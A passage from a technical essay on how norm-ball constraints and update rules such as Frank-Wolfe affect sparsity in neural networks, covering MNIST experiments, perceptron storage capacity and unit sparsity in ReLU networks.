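The starting weights are too small to make up the difference. Glorot initialisation, a common scheme, would draw this layer's weights uniformly from between −0.087 and 0.087, giving an L1 norm of about 340. The norm after training could then be at most about 1,610. To reach even half the limit, the weights would have had to start with an average absolute value of 0.54, more than ten times the Glorot average, so the norm almost certainly stayed below the limit.

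The picture results from the rule of changing one weight at a time, and it would hardly change if the limit were a hundred times looser. Because γ is inversely proportional to the diameter, each addition is 0.15 whatever the radius. In an L1 ball of radius 1,000,000, the oracle would still select the weight with the largest gradient and change it by 0.15, and the unselected weights would keep 99.9% of their starting values instead of 87%.

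This rule may also explain the low accuracy. It makes 9,380 single-weight additions over the whole run, little more than one per weight in the classifier. SGD can change all 7,840 weights at every step, for a total of more than 73 million changes over the same run. Each addition is also fixed at 0.15, even when a weight is close to its best value. The 86.96% accuracy could therefore be due to slow, coarse training rather than to keeping the weights inside an L1 ball.

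### The same sum for the L2 and L-infinity balls

The calculation also applies to the other two norm balls, with the same learning rate and number of steps. In the table, each has the same diameter as the L1 ball. The L-infinity ball therefore has a much smaller radius than the L1 ball, because its diameter is 2√7,840 (about 177) times its radius.

| Region | Radius | Added in one step | Most that the whole run can add |
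|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 10,000 | 0.15 to one weight | 1,310 to the L1 norm |
| L2 ball | 10,000 | a vector of length 0.15 | 1,310 to the Euclidean length |
| L-infinity ball | 113 | 0.0017 to every weight, up or down | 15 to any one weight |

In all three regions, training can cover at most 13% of the distance from the centre to the limit. This maximum share is larger in smaller regions. It equals 1 − e^(−2,814/D) for a region of diameter D and reaches one half when D is about 4,060, which is a radius of about 2,030 for the L2 ball and 23 for the L-infinity ball. Below those sizes, this bound alone does not show that the limit is slack.

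*The Art of Regularization*, a tutorial that trains the same kind of 784 by 10 classifier on MNIST, reports that after 150,000 steps with no penalty the weights ranged from −1.95 to 1.64. An L-infinity limit above 1.95 would not affect that classifier. The Euclidean length of its weights cannot exceed 1.95 × √7,840, or about 173, so an L2 limit above 173 would have no effect either. Only quite tight limits would therefore restrict a classifier like this one. The near-identical accuracies of SGD and the L2 run are consistent with an L2 limit that had no effect, although a limit that restricted the weights slightly could also have produced them.

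When the limit is slack, the L2 run amounts to gradient descent with steps of fixed length, and the L-infinity run amounts to sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

### How an update rule can imitate a limit

A classifier with no hidden layer is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. This loss is convex for such a classifier, so a slack limit on the weights can't change its lowest value. If training in several slack regions reached that minimum, the classifiers would agree on every training image. Their weights could still differ where the data don't determine them, such as at pixels that are always black. Any other differences between the pictures of the weights come from the paths the update rules took and from where training stopped.

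Statisticians have long known that such a route can resemble a constraint. *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms* (Tibshirani, 2014) describes forward stagewise regression, which starts with every weight at zero. Each step changes the weight with the largest absolute gradient by a small fixed amount ε, in the direction that reduces the loss. The method sets no limit on the weights, yet after each step they can closely match the best weights whose L1 norm is no larger than theirs. On a prostate cancer data set with 67 patients and eight predictors, 250 steps with ε = 0.01 traced almost the same path as the exact L1-constrained solutions.

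This is because each step adds a little L1 norm to the weight that lowers the loss fastest, and the method selects that weight again at every step. The number of steps then limits the total L1 norm, as the radius of a constraint would. Tibshirani notes that it can take thousands of steps to reach a model with only tens of nonzero weights.

Frank-Wolfe in a very large L1 ball is almost the same procedure, with ε = 0.15. An L1 run with a slack limit of 10,000 might therefore end near the solution for a much smaller L1 ball that nobody specified. The picture would then be evidence about L1 limits in general, but not about the limit that Pokutta and colleagues set.

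The proof of this resemblance for small steps requires each weight in the exact solution to move in only one direction as the radius grows. Tibshirani points out that this rarely holds in practice and that the two paths can differ widely when predictors are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Even then, stagewise solutions often have a test error similar to that of the exact solutions. The MNIST run also departed from the method by starting from random weights, estimating gradients from batches and taking steps of 0.15. It is unknown how closely the run matched any exact L1 solution.

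*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) proves a related theorem about linear classifiers trained indefinitely by steepest descent, in which each step goes as far downhill as possible for its size, measured by a chosen norm. Frank-Wolfe additions in a norm ball point in the same direction as these steps. The theorem applies to data that the classifier can separate without error. With an exponential loss and small enough steps, the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one with the largest margin relative to the chosen norm. The margin is the gap by which the classifier gets its least certain training example right. For the L1 norm, steepest descent changes one weight at a time and tends towards the direction with the largest L1 margin. A sequence of ever looser L1 limits leads to the same direction.

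No linear classifier separates all the MNIST digits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the weight images. But it does prove that an update rule can favour solutions of a particular shape even when the weights are unconstrained. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis to deep homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. It also relates sign gradient descent to Adam, many researchers' default optimiser, so networks may be biased towards one norm even if their designers never chose a constraint.

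### Images from ordinary penalties

Penalties on weight size are a useful comparison because their solutions don't depend on Frank-Wolfe steps. *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a linear classifier on 5,000 MNIST images with an L1 penalty and draws each digit's weights as an image. Of the 7,840 weights, 80.33% are exactly zero, which leaves about 154 nonzero weights per digit. The test accuracy is 82.12%, which is well below what an L2 penalty can achieve, according to the documentation.

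That accuracy isn't comparable with the 86.96% of Pokutta and colleagues, who trained on all 60,000 images and did not use this penalty. The backgrounds of the weight images are a fairer comparison. In the scikit-learn images, most pixels have zero weight. In the L1 run of Pokutta and colleagues, every pixel that the oracle never selected still has 87% of its random starting weight. A colour scale can hide this difference. If the largest weight in an image is 1.5 and the leftover noise is below 0.08, the noise looks almost blank, so the image can look sparse even if none of its weights is zero.

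An L1 penalty also has to be strong enough to add sparsity. scikit-learn's *L1 Penalty and Sparsity in Logistic Regression* classifies 8 by 8 pixel images of digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. With the weakest penalty shown, the L1 and L2 versions both have 90% accuracy and 4.69% of their weights at zero, so the L1 shape alone adds no sparsity here. Those zeros are three of the 64 weights, probably at pixels that are blank in every image. A penalty this weak is comparable to a slack limit, and the result makes it harder to attribute the sparse look of a run with a slack L1 limit to the L1 region.

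*The Art of Regularization* compares an L2 penalty with a strict L2 limit on the same classifier. The limit is enforced by dividing the whole weight matrix by its Euclidean length, so the weights always lie on the surface of an L2 ball of radius 1. The tutorial finds the two sets of images qualitatively similar. The largest weight was 1.64 with neither constraint, 0.094 with the penalty and 0.08 with the limit. Accuracy fell from 93.2% with neither to 76.0% with the penalty and 71.1% with the limit.

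Accuracy fell even though the region contains weights that would match the unconstrained classifier's 93.2%. The tutorial's classifier has no biases, so dividing all its weights by the same positive number divides all ten scores by that number and leaves the highest score in place. Shrinking the unconstrained classifier to length 1 would therefore preserve its accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because a classifier with small weights cannot give any digit a probability close to 1, and the weights with the lowest loss may then differ from those with the fewest errors. Unfinished training could also be responsible. The tutorial uses extreme settings to exaggerate the contrasts, and warns readers to treat some of the intuitions with caution.

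In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied the L-infinity norm in support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained for a wide margin. They explain that a strong L-infinity penalty tends to give all the weights the same absolute value. Such weights make a classifier harder to fool by altering a few inputs, since no single input has much influence on the output. They measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights by dividing the L1 norm by the product of the number of weights and the L-infinity norm. The result is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/784 when a unit with 784 weights uses only one pixel.

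A hypercube limit tight enough to restrict the weights should therefore produce an image with mostly two flat shades, one for weights at the upper limit and one for those at the lower. Training could not produce such an image at a radius of 113, because no weight could grow by more than about 15.

### Active weights in two larger networks

In their second experiment, Pokutta and colleagues used two networks with hidden layers. They could not show these networks' features as simply, so they counted active weights instead. One network had 26,506 parameters (weights and biases), and the other had 93,322. The smaller total matches a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 32 units, where 25,088 parameters link pixels to the first layer. The larger total matches a small convolutional network, which slides filters of 3 by 3 weights across the image. They trained each network five times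 per region, with ten passes through MNIST each time.

Networks constrained to K-sparse polytopes had fewer active weights than those constrained to the other regions, and networks constrained to the hypercube had more. This is the expected order if the region's corners determine how many weights a network uses. *Compression-aware Training of Neural Networks using Frank-Wolfe*, a 2022 follow-up on making networks smaller, cites the 2020 paper on convergence towards sparse solutions.

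However, these counts use the starting-value rule, which treats a weight as inactive if it ends up even slightly smaller than it began. In the L1 run that produced the images, every weight that the oracle never selected kept 87% of its starting value but would still count as inactive. In an L1 ball or a K-sparse polytope, the count therefore mostly reflects which weights the oracle has selected.

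After the first step, neither network has learned anything useful, but the hypercube network already counts as much denser than the K-sparse one under the rule for active weights, which matches the published ordering. In a K-sparse polytope, at most K nonzero weights per layer can grow, and all the others shrink and become inactive. In the hypercube, every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction that has little to do with its random sign, so about half of the weights move away from zero and stay active.

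The hypercube's count of active weights can also stay high without any learning. Suppose a weight in the small classifier received a gradient with a random sign at every step, at the learning rate used above. After 9,380 steps of 0.0017, it would typically be about 0.15 from its starting value, while a typical starting weight is about 0.04. It would end up larger than it started, and count as active, about four times in five.

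Weights that have no effect on the network's output for any training image also skew comparisons with SGD. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. Plain SGD leaves the weights on these pixels at their starting values, so they count as active under the rule. The smaller network, with 32 units in its first layer, has 2,144 such weights, or 8% of its total. After training with Frank-Wolfe in a K-sparse polytope, the same weights count as inactive.

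### Why the second experiment needs its own calculation

The figure of 87% applies only to the first experiment, where the step size was constant. In the second, Pokutta and colleagues chose each step size so that the step was as long as an ordinary gradient step:

γ = η‖g‖₂ / ‖v − w‖₂,

where η is the learning rate, g the gradient estimate, v the oracle's point and w the current weights. The shrinkage at each step now depends on the length of the gradient, which changes throughout training and differs between layers.

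The result is sensitive to the length of the gradient. In an invented example, the learning rate is 0.1 and the distance from the weights to the oracle's point is 100. After 9,380 steps, an unselected weight would keep 91% of its starting value if the gradient always had length 0.01, 39% if the length were 0.1, and less than 0.01% if it were 1. Without a record of the gradients, we cannot tell whether the inactive weights in these networks were nearly intact or nearly gone, or whether the limits were slack, but the counting rule is flawed in every case.

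Pokutta and colleagues used momentum in this experiment, which could lower the counts further. Momentum uses a running average of gradients, which changes slowly, so the oracle is likely to select the same weights many times in a row and fewer different weights overall.

Counting weights above a fixed threshold avoids the dependence on starting values. Grigas and colleagues treated weights below 0.001 as zero. They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST, using Frank-Wolfe for the two fully connected layers after the filters. In these layers, an average of 1.7% and 13.1% of a unit's incoming weights were above the threshold, compared with 97.2% and 98.8% after training with SGD. When they kept only the largest 5% of weights in both layers, accuracy fell from 98.50% to 98.06% in the Frank-Wolfe network and from 99.11% to 84.38% in the SGD network.

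These results are better evidence of concentrated weights than the 2020 counts because they show that the network worked without most of its connections. The limits were also much tighter. Grigas and colleagues chose each unit's L1 radius from values between 1 and 100, whereas a radius of 10,000 shared by ten units allows an average of 1,000 each. But here too the update rule changed along with the limit.

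### The missing control

Neither 2020 experiment included projected gradient descent with a binding radius. With that method, any difference from SGD must come from the limit. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008) had already given a method for projecting onto an L1 ball in an expected time proportional to the number of weights, in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*. Their tests included MNIST, and they report sparser models than competing algorithms produced.

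The small classifier would be the best place to start, because its convex loss makes the predictions clear. A researcher could first train it without a limit and measure the L1 norm of the result. A radius of a quarter of that norm should be binding, and one of ten times that norm should be slack. Training with both update rules at both radii, from the same starting weights and with the same batches, gives four cases:

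| Radius | Projected gradient descent | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | The same image as SGD | Any difference from SGD comes from the update rule |
| Binding | Any difference from SGD comes from the limit | Should approach the same loss as projection if training is long enough and the steps shrink |

If single pixels stood out only in the Frank-Wolfe column, the update rule would be the cause. If they also appeared with projection at the binding radius, the L1 limit could produce them without the oracle. The stagewise results suggest that both the update rule and the L1 limit may contribute.

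The slack row would also test the counting rule. With a slack limit, projection must give the same active-weight count as SGD under any rule, and a lower count for Frank-Wolfe could not come from a restriction on the weights. Counting the weights above a fixed threshold, then measuring accuracy with all the others removed at once, would show whether the network had stopped using the removed weights.

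The same design would work for the hypercube, using the evenness measure of Demontis and colleagues instead of a count of zeros. A binding hypercube should raise the evenness under both update rules. For the two larger networks, the loss is not convex, so the two rules could reach different minima even at the same binding radius. Separating the effect of the rule from chance would therefore take several runs from different starting weights.

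## When a norm limit produces exact zeros, and how much a constrained unit can store

The MNIST experiments did not show whether the limits or the update rules made weights inactive. Researchers can study the limits alone in a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. For a perceptron with many inputs, they can calculate how many examples the permitted weights can fit, and how many of those weights are exactly zero, without choosing a training method. In these calculations, a weight is active if it is not zero.

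### Storage capacity

The standard task is to memorise random pairs of inputs and outputs. Inputs and correct outputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there is no pattern to learn. A unit's storage capacity is the number of pairs per weight that it can get entirely right. *Sparse learning enabled by constraints on connectivity and function* (Baig and Stepanyants, 2024) defines this as the number at which a random set of pairs has a 50% chance of being learnable.

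Without constraints, the capacity is 2. Thomas Cover proved this in 1965 with a geometric argument, which is easiest to follow for two weights, a threshold of zero and inputs that can take any value. Each input-output pair defines a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, with weights that give the right output on one side and weights that give the wrong output on the other. Four pairs give four lines, which cut the plane into eight wedges, and all the weights in a wedge produce the same four outputs. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of four outputs, so at a load of 2 (four pairs for two weights) the unit can learn half of them.

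For N weights and m pairs in general position, the share of learnable cases equals the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. This share is exactly one half at m = 2N, and it falls sharply around that point when N is large. A unit with 1,000 weights has about a 99% chance of learning 1,900 random pairs but about a 1.5% chance of learning 2,100.

Each correct output carries one bit of information, because 0 and 1 are equally likely. The unconstrained unit therefore stores up to 2 bits per weight.

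### Why an L1 limit alone leaves every weight in use

Baig and Stepanyants held the sum of the absolute weights at a fixed value, which confines the weights to the surface of an L1 ball. The capacity stayed at 2. At capacity the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, and none was exactly zero.

This happens because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales the weighted sum without changing its sign. With a threshold of zero, the unit's answers therefore depend only on the direction of the weight vector. The weights that store a given set of pairs form a cone with its tip at the origin, and every ray in that cone crosses the surface of the L1 ball. The limit excludes no direction, so it gives no advantage to directions that pass through corners.

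An L1 penalty did set 80% of the weights to zero in scikit-learn's digit classifier. That classifier used cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct answer gets a higher probability and so depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. A perceptron's answer is only right or wrong, however large its weights are. The corners of an L1 limit can have an effect only when something makes the size of the weights matter.

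### Thresholds and noise margins

A fixed threshold above zero makes size matter. Suppose a unit has three weights and a threshold of 1, and must output 1 for the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Its weights must then satisfy

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₃ ≥ 1,

if we ignore exact ties. The boundaries no longer pass through the origin, so a small enough weight vector cannot satisfy them. The smallest L1 ball that reaches the permitted weights touches them at (1, 0, 0), one of its corners. The smallest L2 ball touches them at (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), where all three weights are in use. With a threshold of zero, any positive multiple of either vector would do.

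Baig and Stepanyants explain the zeros in the same way. Finding the most pairs a unit can store at a given L1 norm is equivalent to finding the smallest L1 norm that can store a given number of pairs, and the solution to the second problem is often at a corner.

In a large unit, the threshold also fixes the balance between positive and negative weights. Each input has a 50% chance of being 1, so the weighted sum averages half the sum of the weights. The unit gives both answers equally often only if this average is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 times the sum of absolute weights, the positive weights must supply about 90% of that sum and the negative weights about 10%. For this threshold, Baig and Stepanyants calculate that 34% of the weights are zero at capacity. These results depend on both the threshold and the L1 limit. Without the L1 limit, the unit could make its weights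 so large that the threshold became negligible.

A noise margin κ has a similar effect. It requires the weighted sum to be on the correct side of the threshold by at least κ, so noise smaller than κ can't change the answer. Each boundary moves into the half of weight space that its pair permits, and the tip of the cone is no longer at the origin. In the example above, a threshold of zero with κ = 1 gives the same two inequalities and so the same L1 answer, (1, 0, 0). Without a norm limit, the unit could satisfy any margin by enlarging its weights.

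The calculations use the replica method, a statistical physics technique for finding the typical behaviour of systems with many random parts. Baig and Stepanyants checked them by solving problems with 250 weights using linear and mixed-integer programming. These methods search for the best permitted weights instead of following gradients. Their results agreed well with the calculations, which is strong evidence that the zeros come from the limits.

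### Fixed signs and silent weights

In the brain, a connection that excites a neuron generally does not become inhibitory. Neuroscientists model this by fixing the sign of each weight before learning, and call weights that end at exactly zero "silent".

Fixed signs confine the weights to one region. With two weights that must both be at least zero, that region is a quadrant. The quadrant is a cone, so scaling up the weights keeps them inside it. Each new input-output pair the unit must store rules out part of the quadrant. Near capacity, only a narrow region of solutions remains, usually against the quadrant's edge, where some weights are zero.

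Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* that exactly half of a constrained unit's weights are zero at capacity if the unit needs no noise margin. The unit can then store one input-output pair per weight when inputs and outputs are balanced. By symmetry, about half of the weights in an unconstrained unit would have the sign that the constraint forbids.

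Adding a margin raises the share of silent weights. The active weights follow the positive part of a bell curve, and the margin moves its centre below zero. The share of silent weights is 50% when the centre is at zero and 84% when it is one standard deviation below. Lauditi and colleagues cite connection probabilities of about 0.2 and 0.1 for two types of neuron, which would require a large margin in this model.

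Several variants of the model give similar distributions. *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights* finds the same combination of silent weights and a truncated bell curve for units with graded outputs. *A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks* reports more silent weights as the margin grows in simulated networks whose units feed back into one another. *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models* reports that the share of silent weights stays the same when inputs or outputs are mostly 0. Capacity does rise when outputs of 1 are rare, but the gain in information is smaller than the rise in capacity suggests, because a predictable output carries less than one bit.

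A unit with more internal structure can have more than 50% of its weights at zero without a margin. Lauditi and colleagues grouped a unit's inputs into branches, applied a nonlinear function to each branch's sum, and added the results. They trained such units with stochastic gradient descent, projecting the weights onto the permitted region by setting any that became negative to zero. At the largest load that training could handle, up to 70% of the weights were zero, compared with 50% for an ordinary perceptron.

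Whether a norm limit restricts the solution can also depend on the load. *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity* (Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2017) combined fixed signs with a limit on the L2 norm. In a unit with 80% positive weights, almost all solutions at low loads had the largest permitted norm. Above a critical load, the typical norm dropped to a much smaller value, proportional to 1/√N.

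A solution can lie at the limit without needing such large weights. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, the outer 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume, so a solution chosen at random will usually be close to the limit. Rubin and colleagues found that solutions with much smaller weights also existed at every load below capacity. The larger weights instead helped by making signals strong enough to withstand noise arising inside the neuron.

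### Choosing which weights to keep

An unconstrained perceptron can store 2 input-output pairs per weight. Removing half of the weights before learning leaves a smaller perceptron with the same capacity per remaining weight, or 1 pair per original weight. An L0 limit can also keep half of the weights, but which ones are kept is determined during learning. Baig and Stepanyants calculate that this raises the capacity to 1.86 pairs per original weight, 7% below the unconstrained value.

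Finding the best set of weights to keep is generally intractable, so they also studied a simpler rule in which each weight must either be zero or have at least a minimum absolute value. With half of the weights at zero, the capacity is 1.82. The rule needs the L1 limit because without that limit the unit could enlarge its weights until the minimum no longer mattered.

The table compares these results. All of the units also have a fixed L1 norm, and none has a noise margin.

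| Additional limit | Zero weights | Pairs per weight | Pairs per nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold at 0.4 of the L1 norm | 34% | 1.32 | 2 |
| Fixed signs | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Half removed before learning | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| L0 limit of half the weights | 50% | 1.86 | 3.72 |
| Minimum size for nonzero weights | 50% | 1.82 | 3.64 |

A threshold or fixed signs make a unit sparse, but the unit stores no more than one with the same number of weights removed at random. A noise margin makes the stored pairs more robust but gives the worst trade-off between capacity and zeros. The L0 limit gives a much better trade-off because the choice of which weights to keep can also store information. There are about 2ᴺ ways to choose half of N weights, so this choice can store up to one bit per original weight.

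A formula by Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution*, explains the figure of 1.86. They prescribed the whole distribution of a unit's weights and asked how much it could still store. With the weights scaled so that their mean square is 1, and with no noise margin, the capacity is

α = 2ρ².

ρ is calculated from two lists in ascending order, the weights and equally many values from a standard bell curve. It is the average product of the values at matching positions, which is 1 if the weights follow the bell curve and less for any other distribution.

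Two units with the same number of zero weights can have different capacities, depending on which weights are zero. Setting the smaller half of a set of bell-curve weights to zero removes only about 7% of their total squared size. For the weights that remain, ρ² is 0.93 and the capacity is 1.86. If half of the weights are instead zero because they would have had the wrong sign, the rest contain half of the squared size, and the capacity is 1.

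The formula overestimates capacity when weights can only be 1 or −1, as at the corners of a hypercube. It gives a capacity of 1.27, but N such weights have only 2ᴺ possible settings and can't store more than N bits, so the true capacity is at most 1. Zhong and colleagues report that their theory fails only very close to this two-valued case.

Zhong and colleagues also found that whether training succeeds depends on how the distribution is enforced. One method ranks the weights and replaces each with the value of the same rank in the prescribed distribution. Doing this in a single step often left some examples misclassified. They therefore alternated ordinary gradient steps with small movements towards the prescribed values, which reliably found weights that matched the distribution and classified every example correctly. Both methods permitted the same weights, so the failures came from the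 update rule.

### A test on handwritten digits

Random pairs have no structure, and a capacity calculation does not show that training will find the best weights. Baig and Stepanyants therefore tested their constraints on MNIST. They trained ten perceptrons, each to distinguish one digit from the other nine. About 90% of the images show other digits, so a unit that always answered "no" would be about 90% accurate. To account for this, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the digit and the accuracy on the rest, and would be 50% for that unit.

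Units constrained only by a fixed L1 norm used all of their connections and reached a balanced test accuracy of 0.92. Units that could not have small nonzero weights matched this with 15% of their connections. Their best accuracy was 0.94, with 40% of connections according to the paper's results and 45% according to its discussion. Of the constraints tested, this one gave the best trade-off between accuracy and zeros, as the theory had predicted. The L0 limit was not tested because there is no simple way to enforce it while examples arrive one at a time.

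Unlike the capacity calculations, this test depends on an update rule. Whenever a weight fell into the forbidden range, the rule set it to zero with probability 95% and to the minimum permitted size otherwise. A lower probability would have left more weights in use, so the constraint alone did not determine how many connections the units kept. The accuracies still show that the units could work without most of their connections. Baig and Stepanyants leave open whether the method would work in deep networks.

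### How an L2 limit acts on whole units

An L2 limit in a single layer has no corners and does not tend to produce zeros. But the same kind of limit can remove entire units from a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because a unit's incoming weights can grow while its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor without changing the network's function.

Suppose a unit's incoming weight vector has length 2 and its single outgoing weight is 8. Doubling the incoming weights and any bias, while halving the outgoing weight, makes both the length and the outgoing weight 4. This reduces half the sum of the squared weights from ½(2² + 8²) = 34 to ½(4² + 4²) = 16.

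No other rescaling gives a lower value. If the incoming length is a and the outgoing weight has absolute value b, then

½(a² + b²) = ab + ½(a − b)².

Rescaling leaves the product ab unchanged, and the last term is zero only when a and b are equal. The unit's smallest possible cost is therefore ab, which we call its strength. In this example, the strength is 16.

If an L2 limit requires half the sum of all squared weights in a network to be at most B, then any network that meets it has unit strengths that add up to at most B. Conversely, any network whose unit strengths add up to at most B can meet the limit once all its units are balanced. The L2 limit on weights therefore permits exactly the same functions as an L1 limit on the list of unit strengths. Balancing the unit in the example lowers half the sum of its squared weights by 18, which leaves room for other units with a total strength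 of 18.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* extends the penalty version of this equivalence to networks with several outputs, where a unit's strength is the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. If a unit has zero strength, all its weights can be zero, so a first-layer unit in an MNIST classifier with ten outputs would lose its 784 incoming and ten outgoing weights together. Within a unit that remains in use, the limit depends only on the lengths of the two vectors, so it doesn't push individual weights towards zero.

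### When few units result

An L1-type limit does not guarantee that a network uses few units. The balanced unit of strength 16 can be split into two identical units of strength 8, each with an incoming length and outgoing weight of √8, or about 2.83. The two-unit network computes the same function as the one-unit network and has the same total strength and L2 norm.

The main theorems therefore establish that a small optimal network exists. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* notes that, for n training examples, some optimal network has at most n + 1 hidden units, however many units are available. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove a similar result for networks that also have a linear term outside the penalty. The number of units needed is at most the number of examples minus the number of coefficients in that linear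 term. With 100 examples and ten inputs, the linear term has 11 coefficients (ten weights and a constant), so 89 units are enough. Neither result rules out other optimal networks with more units.

Finding a small solution may also be hard. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) shows that training becomes a convex problem if the number of hidden units is unlimited and a suitable norm penalises the output weights. But each step of solving it requires finding the best new unit to add, which is not a convex problem, and Bach found no method that provably does this in a reasonable time.

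For networks with one input, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what the norm measures. A ReLU network with one input draws a line made of straight pieces, and each unit adds a bend whose change of slope equals the unit's strength. If the norm leaves out the biases, which set the positions of the bends, the smallest possible cost of a function f is

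max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

The first term is the total change of slope. The second compares the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters only for functions that are steep but have few bends. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to several inputs.

Consider the four points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3). The slope is 0 between the first two and 2 between the last two, so every function through all four must change its slope by at least 2. Between x = 0 and x = 1, it can do so in several ways:

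| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Hidden units | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat until x = 0.5, then slope 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| The curve x² | unlimited | 2 | 2.30 |

All three have the lowest possible cost when the biases are free, so an L2 limit on the weights allows the one-unit solution but does not favour it over the other two. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit ten points under a very weak L2 penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they computed different functions.

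Including the biases in the norm breaks the tie. A bend at position x then adds √(1 + x²) times its change of slope to the norm, which gives the last column of the table. The one-unit solution now has the lowest norm. Boursier and Flammarion, in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023), studied this case for networks with one input and a free linear term. According to the summary in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026), they showed that the lowest-norm function that fits M examples is unique and needs at most M − 1 units. The choice of which parameters the limit covers can therefore determine whether it favours few units.

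*A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (Del Grande, Brune and Carioni, 2026) proves that, for networks with several inputs, every optimal solution has finitely many distinct units. The paper describes units as points on a sphere, so no bias can vary freely. The geometry of the training inputs sets an upper bound on the number of distinct units. Under further conditions, this number stays the same when the penalty is weak and the labels contain a little noise. A real network could still contain several copies of each unit.

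Removing the copies requires a different penalty. *Global Minimizers of ℓp-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) gives an objective whose global minima are exactly the sparsest networks with one hidden layer that fit the data. To illustrate the idea, suppose the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the unit strengths. One unit of strength 16 adds 4 to the penalty, while two units of strength 8 add about 5.66, so splitting a unit increases the penalty. However, the objective is not convex in the unit strengths, so training may stop at a minimum that isn't global.

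### Balanced and silent units without a limit

The L2 and L1 limits are equivalent in which functions they permit and which solutions are best, but training need not balance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along the way. Since rescaling a unit leaves the loss unchanged, a very small gradient step changes the squared incoming length and the squared outgoing weight by the same amount. In the example with 2 and 8, the squares differ by 60, and without a penalty or a binding limit the difference stays close to 60 throughout training.

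Weight decay reduces the difference slowly. If each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%, the difference halves about every 3,500 steps, so a short run may end before the penalty has acted like an L1 penalty on units. With projected gradient descent, a slack L2 limit never balances the units.

Training can also produce balanced and silent units without a norm limit. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes training that starts with all the weights very close to zero. Early on, the weights stay small but settle into particular directions. In ReLU networks, each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors tend towards equal length, as they would at the minimum of an L2 penalty. In many units, both vectors shrink to almost zero. Experiments suggest that training then alternates between long periods of little progress and sudden drops in the loss as new groups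 of units become active.

Noise in the gradients can have a similar effect. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* derives an upper bound on the effective number of units in the solution that noisy stochastic gradient descent selects. This result concerns the update rule, whereas the earlier theorems concern the best solutions under a norm penalty.

There is no general rule that training without a norm limit leads to few active units. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that, for squared-error loss, no function of the weights can fully describe which solution gradient descent with very small steps reaches, even for a single ReLU unit. It concludes that, for networks with one hidden layer, the bias toward certain solutions cannot in general be reduced to small norms or sparsity. The result also depends on the starting weights and the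 data. If a network trained under an L2 limit ends up with many silent units, showing whether the limit caused them requires a run without it from the same small starting weights.

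## Regions built to make deep networks sparse

An L2 limit can remove whole units from a network with one hidden layer, but only because of how ReLU units rescale. For deeper networks, researchers have chosen constraint regions that control which weights become zero. Depending on the region, these can be single weights anywhere in a layer, all the weights from one input, or all but a chosen number of weights. Most experiments with these regions date from 2019 to 2024, while methods from 2026 aim for a chosen share of zero weights instead of a chosen radius.

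### Scattered weights and whole columns

Scattered zeros save storage, but a standard matrix multiplication still processes every row and column. Deleting a column that is entirely zero makes the matrix smaller. Each column of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights from one input to all the layer's units, so a zero column in the first layer removes an input, such as a pixel, and a zero column in a later layer removes a unit from the layer before.

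The L1,infinity norm is designed to produce columns of zeros. It is the sum of the largest absolute value in each column. Once a column has one large weight, its other weights can grow to the same size without increasing the norm, so the norm favours a few well-filled columns.

Barlaud describes the projection onto an L1,infinity ball using a single number θ for the whole matrix. The projection sets any column whose absolute values sum to θ or less to zero. It reduces the sum of absolute values in every other column by exactly θ, by lowering that column's largest entries to a common ceiling.

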